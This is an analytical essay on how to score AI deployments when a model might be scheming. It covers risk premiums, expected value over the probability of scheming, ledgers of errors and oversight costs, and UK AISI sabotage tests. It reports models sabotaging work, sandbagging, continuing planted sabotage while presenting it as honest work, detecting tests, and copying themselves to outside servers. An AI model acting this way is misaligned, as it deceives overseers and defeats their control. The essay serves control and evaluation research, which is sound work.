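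The approximation becomes inaccurate when a loss would take most of what somebody has. In an example from the OECD, households normally consume 100 units but have a 20% chance of a flood that leaves them with 10. The expected damage is 18. With relative risk aversion of only 1.2, the risk premium adds 24.5, so an evaluator who counted only expected damage would miss more than half the value of preventing the flood.

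### Why copies of a model are one large bet

The figure of 0.25 depends heavily on the assumption of independence. A company that hires 10,000 clerks can expect some to be honest and some not, but 10,000 copies of one model have the same parameters and the same training. If one copy is scheming, the others almost certainly are too. Their actions can be correlated even if they never communicate, because the same goals lead them to similar choices.

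With perfect correlation, there is a 50% chance that all 10,000 actions go wrong and a 50% chance that none do, so the small bets are in effect one large bet. The expected loss is still 50,000, but the developer now loses either 100,000 or nothing. The variance is therefore 2.5 billion and the premium is 2,500, ten thousand times as large as before. (The approximation is a little low. With constant relative risk aversion of 2, the exact premium is about 2,630.)

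Even a weak correlation outweighs the independent part of the risk. If every pair of actions has a correlation of r, the premium is 0.25 × (1 + 9,999r):

| Correlation between any two losses | Risk premium | Premium as a share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.0005% |
| 0.01 | 25 | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 250 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 2,500 | 5% |

Most deployments will lie between these extremes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is scheming. A schemer would spoil half the tasks and an honest model would spoil 2%, with each task spoiled independently of the others. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 50,000 + 0.9 × 2,000 = 6,800, and the premium is about 207, or 3% of the expected loss. Luck on individual tasks accounts for only about 0.04 of that 207. The rest comes from not knowing whether the model is scheming.

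One reply is that a developer's losses fall on many people. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that governments should ignore uncertainty when they evaluate public investments, because each taxpayer bears so little of the risk. *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (Gardner, 1979) quotes their explanation that this result depends on spreading the risk of each investment over many people, not on pooling many investments. The reply therefore works even if every action by every copy of the AI fails together.

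If the developer has 1,000 equal owners, each with wealth of 1,000,000, then each has a 50% chance of losing 100, for a premium of 0.0025. Their premiums add up to 2.5, instead of the 2,500 that a single owner would face. But this depends on the owners having most of their wealth elsewhere. If the company is all they own, each has wealth of 1,000, so the individual premium rises to 2.5 and the total is 2,500 again.

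The wealth they hold elsewhere must also be safe from the same failure. The OECD's formula for the value of a risky project subtracts one premium for the project's own variance and another for its tendency to do well or badly along with the rest of the economy. If the project tends to do well when the rest of the economy does badly, the second premium becomes a bonus. In one OECD example, flood defences gain a farmer £350 if there is a flood and cost £100 if there isn't. With a 20% chance of a flood, they lose £10 on average. But a flood also reduces the farmer's other income from £5,000 to £4,000, so the defences pay out when the farmer most needs money. With relative risk aversion of 1, the bonus of £15 outweighs the £3.40 premium for variance, and the project is worth £1.60.

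A scheming model has the opposite effect, since it does damage wherever its copies are at work. If a developer runs two deployments like the extreme case above, and both succeed or fail together, the total premium is 10,000, rather than twice 2,500. If most companies relied on the same model, the owners' other investments would fall together, and Arrow and Lind's reply would be much weaker. *A note on the Arrow-Lind theorem* (1977) pointed out that the theorem also requires a project to have no effect on taxes, but an irrigation project, for example, would raise farmers' taxable incomes.

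A risk-averse developer can still use a single number. It can subtract the premium from the expected value to get the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that is just as good as the gamble. In the worst case in the table, leaving out the premium understates how bad the losses are by about 5%. Many estimates of the losses will be off by more than that. But the premium could reverse a close choice between two plans, especially if a scheming model would cause much larger losses under one of them.

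### How likely scheming is

The two scores now have the same unit, but each still assumes something different about the model. From here on, let p be the probability that the model is scheming (earlier it stood for the chance that a schemer causes a catastrophe). The expected value of the deployment is then

EV = (1 − p)U + pS

Two hypothetical plans use the same model. Plan A relies on the model heavily, with U = 100 and S = 40. Plan B gives up some good work to lose less to sabotage, with U = 90 and S = 70. Plan A is worth 100 − 60p and plan B is worth 90 − 20p. Both are worth 85 at p = 0.25, and plan B is better at any higher p.

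When stakes are low, an evaluator can subtract the harm from the benefit within each score, but this doesn't show whether the model is honest. A developer who is sure that S = 40 and U = 100 for plan A still needs p to calculate the plan's value.

This is easy to miss if researchers report only S, the amount of useful work they can get from a model that is trying to spoil it. Ranking plans by S alone amounts to setting p = 1, and it always selects plan B, since 70 is more than 40. If the true probability is 5%, plan A is worth 97 and plan B only 89, so the developer loses 8 units by assuming the model is certain to be scheming. Ranking by U alone is the opposite mistake. At p = 0.5, it selects plan A, which is worth 70, over plan B, which is worth 80.

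Control researchers have reason to assume the worst when a catastrophe is possible, because the assumption makes little difference to which plan they choose. Suppose a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000,000 units, and plan B makes it one percentage point less likely if the model is scheming. That percentage point is worth 10,000 units to S, far more than any difference in the work, so plan B is better whenever p is above about 0.1%. Someone who thinks scheming has a 2% probability will therefore choose the same plan as someone who is certain of it, whereas in the low-stakes version they will choose different plans.

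Probably the most serious objection to the single number is that nobody knows p very precisely. Two evaluators who agree about every score could still disagree about the best plan because one puts p at 5% and the other at 50%. This disagreement matters less than it may seem, because the developer needs to know only whether p is above or below 0.25, and a wrong choice loses much only when p is far from that point. The loss is 40 units multiplied by the distance between p and 0.25, so if p is really 0.2 and the developer chooses plan B, it loses 2 units out of 88.

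The threshold depends on the other premises too. If the value of work is its square root, as in the example of diminishing returns, U and S become 10 and 6.3 for plan A and 9.5 and 8.4 for plan B. Plan B is then better whenever p is above about 20%, because losing a lot of work at once lowers the value more than it would if every unit of work were worth the same.

Better evidence about p is also valuable. Redwood Research notes that developers can make better tradeoffs between risks once they know more about how important each one is. Suppose p is currently estimated at 0.25, where either plan is worth 85 units. Even a partial study of the model's goals would help. If it is equally likely to lower p to zero or raise it to 0.5, the developer can choose plan A in the first case, for 100 units, and plan B in the second, for 80. The average is 90, so the study is worth 5 units in expectation.

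The division into schemers and honest models is rough. A model might have no hidden goals and still cut corners badly on hard tasks. An evaluator can easily extend the formula to such cases by giving each kind of model its own probability and value and adding up the products, but each extra kind requires two more estimates.

### A plan that no probability selects

Suppose there is a third plan, C, with U = 94 and S = 50. It is on the Pareto frontier, because plan A has a lower S and plan B has a lower U. Yet it never has the highest expected value:

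| Probability of scheming (p) | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 94 |
| 0.1 | 94 | 88 | 89.6 |
| 0.25 | 85 | 85 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 80 | 72 |
| 1 | 40 | 70 | 50 |

Plan C beats plan B only when p is below one in six, and beats plan A only when p is above 0.375, so no value of p makes it beat both. On a graph with U on one axis and S on the other, the straight line from A to B passes through S = 58 at U = 94, and C lies below it. Any weighted sum of U and S with positive weights scores A or B higher than a plan below the line between them.

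A developer who requires S to be at least 45 and then looks for the most useful plan would still reject A and prefer C to B. Scoring plans with a single number may therefore seem to rule out a reasonable option in C.

In many low-stakes deployments, the developer can do better by dividing the tasks between plans A and B. If it handles 40% of them under A and 60% under B, it gets U = 94 and S = 58, which is as useful as C and safer. If it needs only S = 45, it can use B for a sixth of the tasks and get U of about 98. This assumes additivity, and that each plan works as well on some of the tasks as on all of them.

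Some choices cannot be divided this way. A company might have to make a single decision for all its tasks about whether its models can use a shared database. If A, B and C were the only options, an evaluator who reported only the expected value would never recommend C, even to a developer whose minimum for S made C the right choice. Leaving C out would not harm a developer who only wants the highest expected value.

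### What tests reveal about p

In an AISI study, Souly and colleagues looked for direct evidence that models would sabotage safety research. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and had to improve, change or monitor the behaviour of an AI model. A second model simulated the users and the results of the assistant's commands. The researchers varied the purpose and method of the research, whether it would change the assistant itself, and whether the assistant worked alone or with a user. Every scenario gave the assistant a chance to do worse work than it could.

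Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but people reviewed a sample and judged every case in it to be a false alarm. The models had mostly given reasonable justifications for choices that were not the best available.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports a later round of tests, from 2026, that used 297 scenarios and four newer models. These were pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Again, no model sabotaged the research unprompted. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 also almost never refused to help, so the earlier loss of usefulness had nearly disappeared in those two.

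The institute also tested what the assistant did when it took over a task that already contained the beginnings of a sabotage attempt. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 did 4% of the time, Opus 4.6 did 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. Mythos Preview was also much more likely than Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 to present the sabotage it continued as honest work. This behavior would lower S if the model were scheming, but it doesn't show that the model is scheming.

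The 7% figure is the share of cases in which a model continues sabotage that something else began, so it would be a mistake to use it in the formula as p, the probability that the model has hidden goals of its own. UK AISI thinks models that continue sabotage may also be more likely to start it, but says the relationship is still unclear. The figure is more directly useful for companies where several models share work. If 1% of tasks reached Mythos Preview with sabotage already under way, and it behaved as it did in the tests, it would actively continue the sabotage in about 7 tasks out of 10,000.

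The absence of unprompted sabotage does not give an estimate of p either. Zero cases in 297 independent trials would normally put the rate of sabotage in such trials below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But the scenarios are variations on a few themes, and a scheming model might behave well in all of them. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when very confident it would not be caught, or in response to a trigger they did not test.

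Models can also often tell that they are in a test. In the earlier study, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 36.3% with it. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. In the later round, all four models could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that this makes test results a weaker basis for policy than many current frameworks assume.

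Anthropic, the developer of Mythos Preview, does not believe that the model has dangerous, coherent goals of the kind that would raise its main risks, though it has seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. Anthropic's assessment is some reason to lower p, but the company has an interest in the answer, and the assessment draws partly on tests with the same weaknesses.

How far a clean result should lower p depends on how many schemers the tests would expose. Call this share d, and assume that an honest model always passes. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of scheming after a clean result is

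p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p was 30% before the tests, so that plan B was the better choice. If the tests would expose half of all schemers, a clean result lowers p to about 18%, and the developer should switch to plan A. If they would expose only a tenth, p falls to about 28% and plan B is still better. Switching makes sense only if the tests would expose more than about 22% of schemers. Nobody can tell from AISI's results whether they would, because none of the models it tested is known to be a schemer.

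## How the total value of a deployment is defined

U and S are both expected values, so an evaluator has to decide how to value a finished deployment before estimating either. The total deployment value, V, is the worth of the correct work minus the cost of reviewing work that people discard, the damage from believed errors, and the cost of oversight. A believed error is a wrong result that passes review and that somebody then acts on, such as a faulty sales forecast that a shop uses to order stock.

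If each correct task is worth 1 unit, then

V = g − cx − hb − O

where

- g is the number of tasks the model gets right.
- x is the number of wrong results that reviewers discard, and c is the cost of reviewing each one.
- b is the number of believed errors, and h is the average damage from each one.
- O is the cost of oversight, such as monitoring and routine checks, which the company pays whether or not the work turns out to be wrong.

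U is the expected value of V if the model is not scheming, and S is the expected value of V if it is.

### A ledger of 1,000 tasks

Suppose a company gives a model 1,000 tasks. The model gets 800 right. Reviewers catch and discard 150 wrong results, at a cost of 0.2 units each. Another 50 wrong results get past them and do 4 units of damage each. Oversight costs 60 units. The total value is

V = 800 − (0.2 × 150) − (4 × 50) − 60 = 510

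The table compares this with the aligned counterpart and the trusted model on the same tasks. The trusted model makes far more mistakes, but they are easier to spot and it needs less oversight.

| | Model | Aligned counterpart | Trusted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tasks | 800 | 950 | 590 |
| Wrong and discarded | 150 | 45 | 400 |
| Wrong and believed | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Worth of correct work | 800 | 950 | 590 |
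| Review of discarded work | −30 | −9 | −80 |
| Damage from believed errors | −200 | −20 | −40 |
| Oversight | −60 | −60 | −20 |
| **V** | **510** | **861** | **450** |

The model is worth 351 units less than its aligned counterpart. It gets 150 fewer tasks right, which accounts for less than half of the difference. Most of the rest, 180 units, comes from 45 extra believed errors.

Catching a believed error saves 3.8 units, because the company pays 0.2 for the review instead of suffering 4 units of damage. Extra checks that cost 100 units are therefore worth buying only if they catch at least 27 more of the 50 believed errors.

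The result also depends heavily on h, the damage per believed error. At h = 4, the model is worth 60 more than the trusted model. At h = 5.5 they are worth the same, and above that the trusted model is worth more, even though it gets 210 fewer tasks right. The evaluator therefore needs a reasonably good estimate of h and has to decide which losses to include in it.

### Choosing a baseline

Whether 510 is a good result depends on what the company would otherwise have done. If it would have left the tasks undone, it has gained 510 units. If it would have used the trusted model, it has gained only 60, and it had to deploy a possible schemer to get them.

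The recovery share expresses the gain over the trusted model as a part of the largest gain the company could have hoped for:

Recovery share = (V − V of trusted model) / (V of aligned counterpart − V of trusted model)

In the ledger this is (510 − 450) / (861 − 450), or about 15%. Yet the model gets 84% as many tasks right as its aligned counterpart. The two figures differ so much because the recovery share subtracts what the trusted model would have delivered anyway and also charges for errors and oversight. Either change alone would bring the 84% down to a little under 60%:

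| | Correct tasks | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Measured from zero | 84% | 59% |
| Measured from the trusted model | 58% | 15% |

A model with a low recovery share can still be worth using, because the 15% applies only if the model is scheming. If the chance of scheming is 10%, and an honest model would do as well as the aligned counterpart, the expected value is 0.9 × 861 + 0.1 × 510, or about 826. This is 91% of the way from the trusted model's value to the counterpart's. In this example the company should use the stronger model however likely scheming is, because even a schemer is worth more than the trusted model's 450.

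V also depends on what happens to discarded work, which has no value in the ledger. If the company instead passed those tasks to the trusted model and still got the usual 0.45 units per task, V would rise from 510 to 577.5 and the counterpart's value from 861 to about 881. The recovery share would double, to about 30%. The 0.45 figure is probably too high here, since tasks that a strong model fails are likely to be harder than average for a weak one.

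For a fixed set of tasks, the recovery share ranks plans in the same order as V, as long as the evaluator keeps the same two reference values. It is easy to change one by accident. Suppose heavier checks raise the cost of oversight from 60 to 160 and catch 24 of the 50 believed errors. V falls to 501.2, so the heavier checks make the plan worse. The same checks also lower the aligned counterpart's value from 861 to 761 if they catch none of its errors. An evaluator who recalculates the share with this lower ceiling gets 51.2 / 311, or 16%, which makes the worse plan look better. With the ceiling held at 861, the share correctly falls to 12%.

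The share is also unreliable when the trusted model is nearly as good as the aligned counterpart. If the trusted model were worth 800, the gap would be only 61 units, and a V of 510 would give a recovery share of about −475%. The deployment would be worth 290 units less than the trusted model, but the percentage is so large mostly because the gap is small. A company choosing between plans can avoid both problems by comparing V directly. The share is more useful to researchers comparing results across tasks of different sizes.

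### The performance gap recovered

The recovery share has a precedent in research on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied this problem by having a weak model supervise a strong one. They first trained a small model on correct answers and measured its performance. They then trained a large model on the small model's answers, including its mistakes. Finally, they trained the same large model on correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

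Their measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR), compares the three results:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model scores 60%. If the large model scores 75% after learning from the small model and 90% after learning from correct answers, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. The PGR is zero if the large model does no better than the small model, and 100% if the small model's mistakes do no harm.

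On language tasks, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4. They recovered nearly 80% with a training method that encouraged the large model to trust its own confident predictions. They did much worse on reward modelling, or predicting how people would rate a chatbot's answers. Later researchers have kept the same formula, including in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025).

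The recovery share replaces the weak supervisor with the trusted model, the strong ceiling with the aligned counterpart, and test performance with V. The new ceiling is harder to measure. Burns and colleagues could measure theirs by training a model on the correct answers, which they had, but a company that suspects its model of scheming has no aligned copy to compare it with.

Researchers can get round this by starting with an ordinary model and making it misbehave. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues trained a model to underperform deliberately, known as sandbagging. They then tested whether further training, supervised only by weaker models, could restore its real ability in competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and competitive programming.

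The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* gives the main result as an elicitation rate, the share of the model's true ability that training recovers. The best method recovered between 88% and 99%. Ryd and colleagues stress that this depends on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. The Decoder reports that when the model could tell, recovery on mathematics fell to 36% with the weakest supervisor.

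A high elicitation rate is encouraging, but it isn't enough to determine the recovery share. Suppose an honest model would score 90%, the retrained sandbagger scores 79%, and a trusted model scores 70%. The sandbagger now scores 88% of what the honest model would. But the stronger model was worth using for its 20-point advantage over the trusted model, and training has recovered 9 of those points, or 45%.

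The tasks were also short and had answers that researchers could mark, so nobody acted on a wrong answer and h played no part. In a real deployment, the remaining errors could do a lot of harm even if there were few of them. The Decoder adds that the tests did not distinguish deliberate underperformance from honest failure. This matters less for V than it would for a study of motives, because a wrong sales forecast does the same damage whether or not the model meant it to be wrong.

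### Accuracy, money and speed

Accuracy is the easiest unit because an evaluator only has to count correct answers. But it treats every task as equally valuable and every error as equally harmless. If the model in the ledger still got 800 tasks right but 150 of its errors were believed instead of 50, its accuracy would stay at 80%, but V would fall from 510 to 130.

Prices allow some tasks to count for more than others. SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark, has more than 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork, for which clients had paid over $1 million in total. A model earns the price of each job it completes successfully. The largest jobs were worth up to $32,000, as much as 320 fixes at $100 each. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of AI benchmarks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned about $403,000 in early tests. It passed 26.2% of the programming jobs and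 44.9% of the management jobs, in which it had to choose the best of several technical proposals.

Paying only for successful work still leaves out most of the ledger. A client who rejects bad code pays nothing but loses the time spent finding out it was bad, and one who accepts it may lose much more than the price of the job. If every job had the same price, a model with the results in the ledger would earn 800 units, and the other 290 would not be counted.

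*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, estimates the price of each task by multiplying the time a professional would need by the median hourly wage in the relevant occupation. The benchmark's 1,320 tasks, such as preparing slides, spreadsheets and design files, come from 44 occupations and take an expert seven hours on average.

For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts compared the models' work with a professional's without knowing which was which. When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work the experts judged at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of cases.

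Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time and money a model could save an expert who reviews its work and does the task personally if the result is not good enough. This is close to the way V treats discarded work. Take a seven-hour task and suppose that reviewing the model's attempt takes one hour. If the attempt is good enough with probability q, the expert spends on average

1 + 7(1 − q) hours

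At q = 47.6%, this is about 4.7 hours, which saves the expert 2.3 hours. The expert saves time whenever q is above 1/7, so a model that usually fails can still be worth trying.

This calculation assumes that the expert never accepts bad work. If the expert accepts bad work on 5% of tasks and each error takes 28 hours to fix, the fixes add an average of 1.4 hours per task and reduce the time saved from 2.3 hours to 0.9. The expert will probably accept some bad work, because professional work is hard to judge. The human graders in *GDPval* agreed with one another only 71% of the time, although many of their disagreements may have been about style and layout.

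Wages and prices measure what work costs, which for safety research can be very different from what the work is worth. Money is a better unit for routine work, because a company that could hire someone else to do the same task would not pay much more than the going rate.

Shlegeris defines usefulness as speed of progress, which he calls effective serial speed. This definition suits long projects better. "Serial" refers to steps that have to follow one another. Suppose a project has ten steps of four weeks each. If the model makes an error in the second step and nobody notices until the end of the sixth, the team has to redo five steps. The project then takes 60 weeks instead of 40, so the team works at two-thirds of its normal speed. If the ten steps were unrelated tasks, the same error would add about four weeks of work.

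Measuring speed also captures delays that add little to the monetary cost. For example, a safety check can cost a few dollars but hold up the next step for two days. A company can also buy more computing power and run twice as many tasks at once without finishing any sooner, if each task has to wait for the same decision.

Redwood Research's definition measures a developer's speed against that of one that ignores the danger from its own AI, so, oddly, effective speed can exceed 100% when sabotage is common. Suppose the careless developer would lose 30% of its progress to sabotage, while a careful one spends 10% of its effort on safety checks and then loses only 5% of what remains. The careless developer progresses at 70% of the rate it could reach with an honest model and no checks, and the careful one at 85.5%. By Redwood's definition, the careful developer's effective speed is 85.5/70,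 or 122%, so the checks have made its AI more useful. The checks also raise V, which counts both the effort they take and the work they save.

An evaluator still has to convert speed into value before comparing it with other losses. A 20% drop in speed turns a 12-month project into a 15-month one. That three-month delay might do little harm to one company but cause another to lose its market to a competitor.

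### More output and less value

Companies often measure AI by how much it produces, since their software records this automatically. In programming, common measures include the number of lines of code and the number of commits, which are sets of changes saved together. Customers don't benefit from the code until the company releases the software, and two studies from 2026 show how much can be lost before release.

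Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, when such tools were less widespread. Developers who used every generation of tools, up to agents that work by themselves, made 180% more commits. They worked on 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (versions of the software packaged for users). An evaluator who valued the tools by commits would report a gain six times as large as one who valued them by releases.

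The contrast was even greater for agents that work alongside a programmer, which increased lines of code by 741% but releases by about 20%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to bottlenecks at later stages, where people still have to review, combine and publish what the AI writes. Their estimates imply that extra code is a poor substitute for this human effort.

More releases don't necessarily mean more use either. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000 to 50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But new apps did not get more ratings in total during their first three months, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. On Google's Android store, new releases stopped falling and partly recovered, while total downloads of new apps stayed roughly level.

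These figures may understate what the tools are worth. Good apps can take more than three months to find users, and people have limited attention for new ones. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, and a commit that fixes a bug in an existing product is valuable even if it leads to no extra release. The study gives good evidence that commits exaggerate the gain, but releases and downloads are also imperfect measures of V.

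*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at one software company. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. The company had reached that goal by April 2026, when the average active developer was producing 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

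AI caused only part of this increase. After allowing for company-wide changes, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. They also checked whether developers had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the goal, and found that the typical pull request had become larger. But they say their checks "do not show the value of the added code".

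Spending on the main AI tool also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, so tool fees per pull request increased more than tenfold. The whole company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

AI-written changes may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. He et al. found no extra rounds at their company, but the AI-written changes received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to acceptance.

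The company coped mainly by having people review a smaller share of pull requests, which fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Since the total number of pull requests had more than tripled, the number without a comment from a person roughly quadrupled. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and their coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

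He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. This is some evidence that believed errors did not become much more common, but it is fairly weak, because these measures miss faults that nobody has found yet and code that works but will be hard to maintain.

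Two deployments can complete the same number of tasks and still differ in total value. Suppose the company gives the model 2,000 tasks instead of 1,000, and the model is as accurate as before, with 1,600 right and 400 wrong. If the reviewers have no extra time and still catch only 150 errors, the other 250 are believed. With 60 still deducted for oversight, V is 1,600 − 30 − 1,000 − 60 = 510, the same as for 1,000 tasks. If the reviewers had caught the same proportion of errors as before, with the same oversight deduction per task, V would have doubled to 1,020.

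## Which costs of sabotage count

In the ledger of 1,000 tasks, the model is worth 510 units and its aligned counterpart 861. If the model is sabotaging its work, the company loses the difference of 351 units, but that figure depends on which losses the evaluator includes. Manufacturers have a similar problem when they add up what defects cost them. According to Quality Magazine, the cost of quality covers any cost that a company would not have paid "if quality were perfect".

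Similarly, a cost in a deployment counts as a cost of sabotage if the company would have avoided it had the aligned counterpart done the work. V also includes other costs, such as those of honest mistakes and routine oversight, because the company bears those too.

### Withheld effort

The model in the ledger gets 800 tasks right, and its aligned counterpart would have got 950 right. If the model is holding back, the company has lost 150 units of work. The ledger already includes this loss, because the model's credit is 800 units rather than 950. An evaluator who also enters 150 units as damage from sabotage counts the loss twice and gets a V of 360. This is below the trusted model's 450, so the company would switch to the trusted model and lose 60 units.

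The evaluator can calculate the total correctly in two ways. The first is to start from zero, add the work delivered and subtract the costs, which gives 510. The second is to start from the aligned counterpart's 861 and subtract the 150 units of missing work, 21 of extra review and 180 of extra damage caused by sabotage, which also gives 510. An evaluator who starts from zero and also subtracts the missing work counts that loss twice.

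The same mistake can occur in h, the damage from a believed error. A wrong result does harm and also leaves the company without the right result, but g already accounts for the missing result by excluding it. If the evaluator also includes that missing unit in h, making it 5 instead of 4, the 50 believed errors lower V by 50 units too much.

A model can also withhold only part of its effort. For example, it might see a way to make a program run twice as fast and not mention it. The evaluator should score the program at its value as delivered, and add or subtract nothing for the faster version, which counts only in the aligned counterpart's total.

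### Wrong work that reviewers catch

In quality management, ASQ's *Cost of Quality* calls the costs of a defect internal failure costs if it is found before the customer receives the product and external failure costs if it is found afterward. A wrong result that reviewers discard is an internal failure. Its only entry in the ledger is the 0.2 units of review, because nobody acts on the result or redoes the task.

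Suppose that staff do redo the discarded tasks, at a cost of 0.7 units each. The company then pays 0.9 units for review and rework but receives a correct result worth 1, so each discarded task adds 0.1 units to V. Both the cost of the rework and the value of the finished work belong in the total. An evaluator who enters only the cost gets a very different answer:

| Treatment of discarded tasks | V of the model | V of the trusted model |
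|---|---|---|
| Nobody redoes them | 510 | 450 |
| Staff redo them, and V includes the finished work | 555 | 570 |
| Staff redo them, and V includes only the cost | 405 | 170 |

If the score includes the finished work, the trusted model comes out slightly ahead of the other model. Reviewers discard 400 wrong results from the trusted model and 150 from the other, so the trusted model gains more when staff can repair them cheaply. If the score leaves out the finished work, the other model seems to be worth more than twice as much.

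### Believed errors and what people build on them

Suppose a research assistant falsifies an experiment, and the team runs four follow-up experiments because of the result. If each follow-up wastes 1 unit of work, the falsification has done 4 units of damage. These losses count because the team would not have run the follow-ups if the assistant had been honest. If one of the follow-ups is useful for another project, the damage is correspondingly smaller.

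The four follow-ups will probably reach wrong conclusions as well. An evaluator who records these as four more believed errors, each doing 4 units of damage, will count 20 units for a single falsification that did 4. To avoid this, the evaluator can trace later errors back to their source and record all the damage there. If the model separately falsifies a follow-up, that is a new error, but only the additional harm should count.

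The damage also depends on how long the error goes unnoticed. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, models violations of arms treaties by assuming that the inspector's loss grows in proportion to the time before detection. If an error that people believe does half a unit of damage a week, it does 4 units if someone finds it after eight weeks and 10 if someone finds it after twenty. Proportional growth is a simplification, since the damage might accelerate as more people rely on the result, or stop when the project ends.

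Raising h from 4 to 10 cuts the model's V from 510 to 210, below the trusted model's 450. The higher h may also apply to the trusted model's 10 believed errors, but that would lower its V only to 390. The company's choice of model can therefore depend on whether it usually finds errors within two months or within five.

### Delay

The cost of a delay is the value of what it prevents the company from doing. Suppose reviewers reject a faulty database design and a replacement takes two weeks. If the team has other useful work to do in the meantime, the company may lose almost nothing. If the delay postpones a product launch and the company loses sales worth 15 units, V should fall by 15, in addition to the cost of review.

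Delay is easy to count twice because it often consists of work whose cost is already included. If a team spends two weeks redoing a design, the evaluator should count the team's labour and any sales lost to the delay, but should not add a separate charge for the two weeks. Similarly, if an evaluator measures usefulness as speed of progress, as Redwood Research sometimes does, rework already lowers the score by slowing the project, so it should not be subtracted again.

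### Checks and false alarms

The company in the ledger pays 60 units for oversight whether the model is scheming or honest. The possibility of sabotage, rather than sabotage itself, causes this cost, since a company that knew its model was honest could spend less. This cost therefore lowers both U and S. This matters when comparing safety measures, because a measure that reduces sabotage still has a cost when the model is honest.

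False alarms are another loss from checking. If a reviewer spends an hour checking suspicious code that turns out to be sound, the company loses the hour, and if the reviewer throws the code away, it loses the code too. Suppose reviewers in the ledger wrongly discard 40 of the 800 correct results. Each discarded result loses 1 unit of work and 0.2 units of review, so V falls by 48, to 462.

Avenhaus's model of arms control also counts false alarms as harmful. A false alarm harms the inspector less than a detected violation does, and an undetected violation harms it most. False alarms also harm the inspected country, which gives it less reason to obey the treaty, because obeying no longer protects it completely.

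### The response to a caught model

A company that catches its model misbehaving prevents one kind of harm but may face another. The critic of the usefulness scores in control papers gave the example of a model caught copying itself to outside servers, which led to months of disruption. The company would have avoided that disruption with an honest model, so the disruption belongs in S, along with any benefit from the response to the incident.

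The size of the effect depends on whether the response works. Suppose a company gives the model in the ledger 1,000 tasks a month for a year and catches it at the end of the third month. The company then uses the trusted model for three months, spends 900 units on retraining and audits, and brings the original model back with extra precautions that cost 60 units a month. That model is then as good as its aligned counterpart if retraining works, and goes on as before if it fails.

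| | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–12 | Retraining and audits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company never catches the model | 1,530 | 1,530 | 3,060 | 0 | 6,120 |
| Caught, and retraining works | 1,530 | 1,350 | 4,806 | −900 | 6,786 |
| Caught, and retraining fails | 1,530 | 1,350 | 2,700 | −900 | 4,680 |
| Trusted model all year | 1,350 | 1,350 | 2,700 | 0 | 5,400 |

Over the year, the response leaves the company better off than never noticing the sabotage only if retraining has at least a 68% chance of working. If retraining fails, the company would have done better to use the trusted model from the start, even though the stronger model never delivered less in a month than the trusted one. So the critic was right that an evaluator can't assume a caught attack does no harm. But an evaluator who counts the disruption and ignores the better work that may follow repeats the mistake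 about redone tasks.

An honest model can trigger the same response. If the company wrongly concludes that the aligned counterpart is scheming, it loses three months of better work, spends 900 units on retraining and audits, and adds precautions it doesn't need, for a total loss of 2,493 units. Even a 2% chance of this would lower U by about 50 units over the year.

### Harm outside the task

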